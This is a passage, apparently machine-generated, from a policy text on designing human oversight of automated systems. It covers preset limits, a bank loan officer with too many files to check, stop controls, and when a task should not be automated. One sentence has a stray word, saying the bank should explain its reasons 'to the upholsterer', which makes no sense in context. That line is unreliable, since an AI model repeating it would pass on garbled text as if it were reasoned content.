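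| Limits set in advance | Actions are too fast or too numerous to check one at a time, and someone can test the limits | Whoever sets the limits and inspects the results, and the provider for making the system follow them |

A deployer can use several of these together. For example, a bank's credit committee might set limits on refusals, while a loan officer answers the software's questions about gaps in income and makes the final choice. But a longer exchange takes time. If the officer has 72 seconds to answer six questions, she has 12 seconds for each, and she would probably do better to spend the time reading the tax return. Extra questions also mostly add delay if the software already has all the facts her answers would provide.

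A stop control suits a delivery drone that can land safely, but not a car in the fast lane or a benefits system that leaves a claimant without payment when it stops.

When the ratio is below 1, some cases go unchecked, and the person who set the workload should answer for them. A bank that gives its officer 400 files has in effect decided that at least 320 of them won't get a proper check. It may have good reasons, such as a low error rate and an easy appeal, and it should be able to explain them to the upholsterer. The officer should answer for which files she chose to read and how she read them. If she signs the rest because her job requires it, that shouldn't make her responsible for the bank's decision. She has some responsibility to say that she can't keep up, if the bank gives her a safe way to do so.

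No design is suitable when a system acts too fast for anyone to intervene, its errors are severe and irreversible, stopping it is dangerous, and nobody can test its limits properly. Adding a person won't make such a system acceptable. The deployer should slow the process down or narrow the task until one of the designs fits. If that isn't possible, the deployer should not automate the task.
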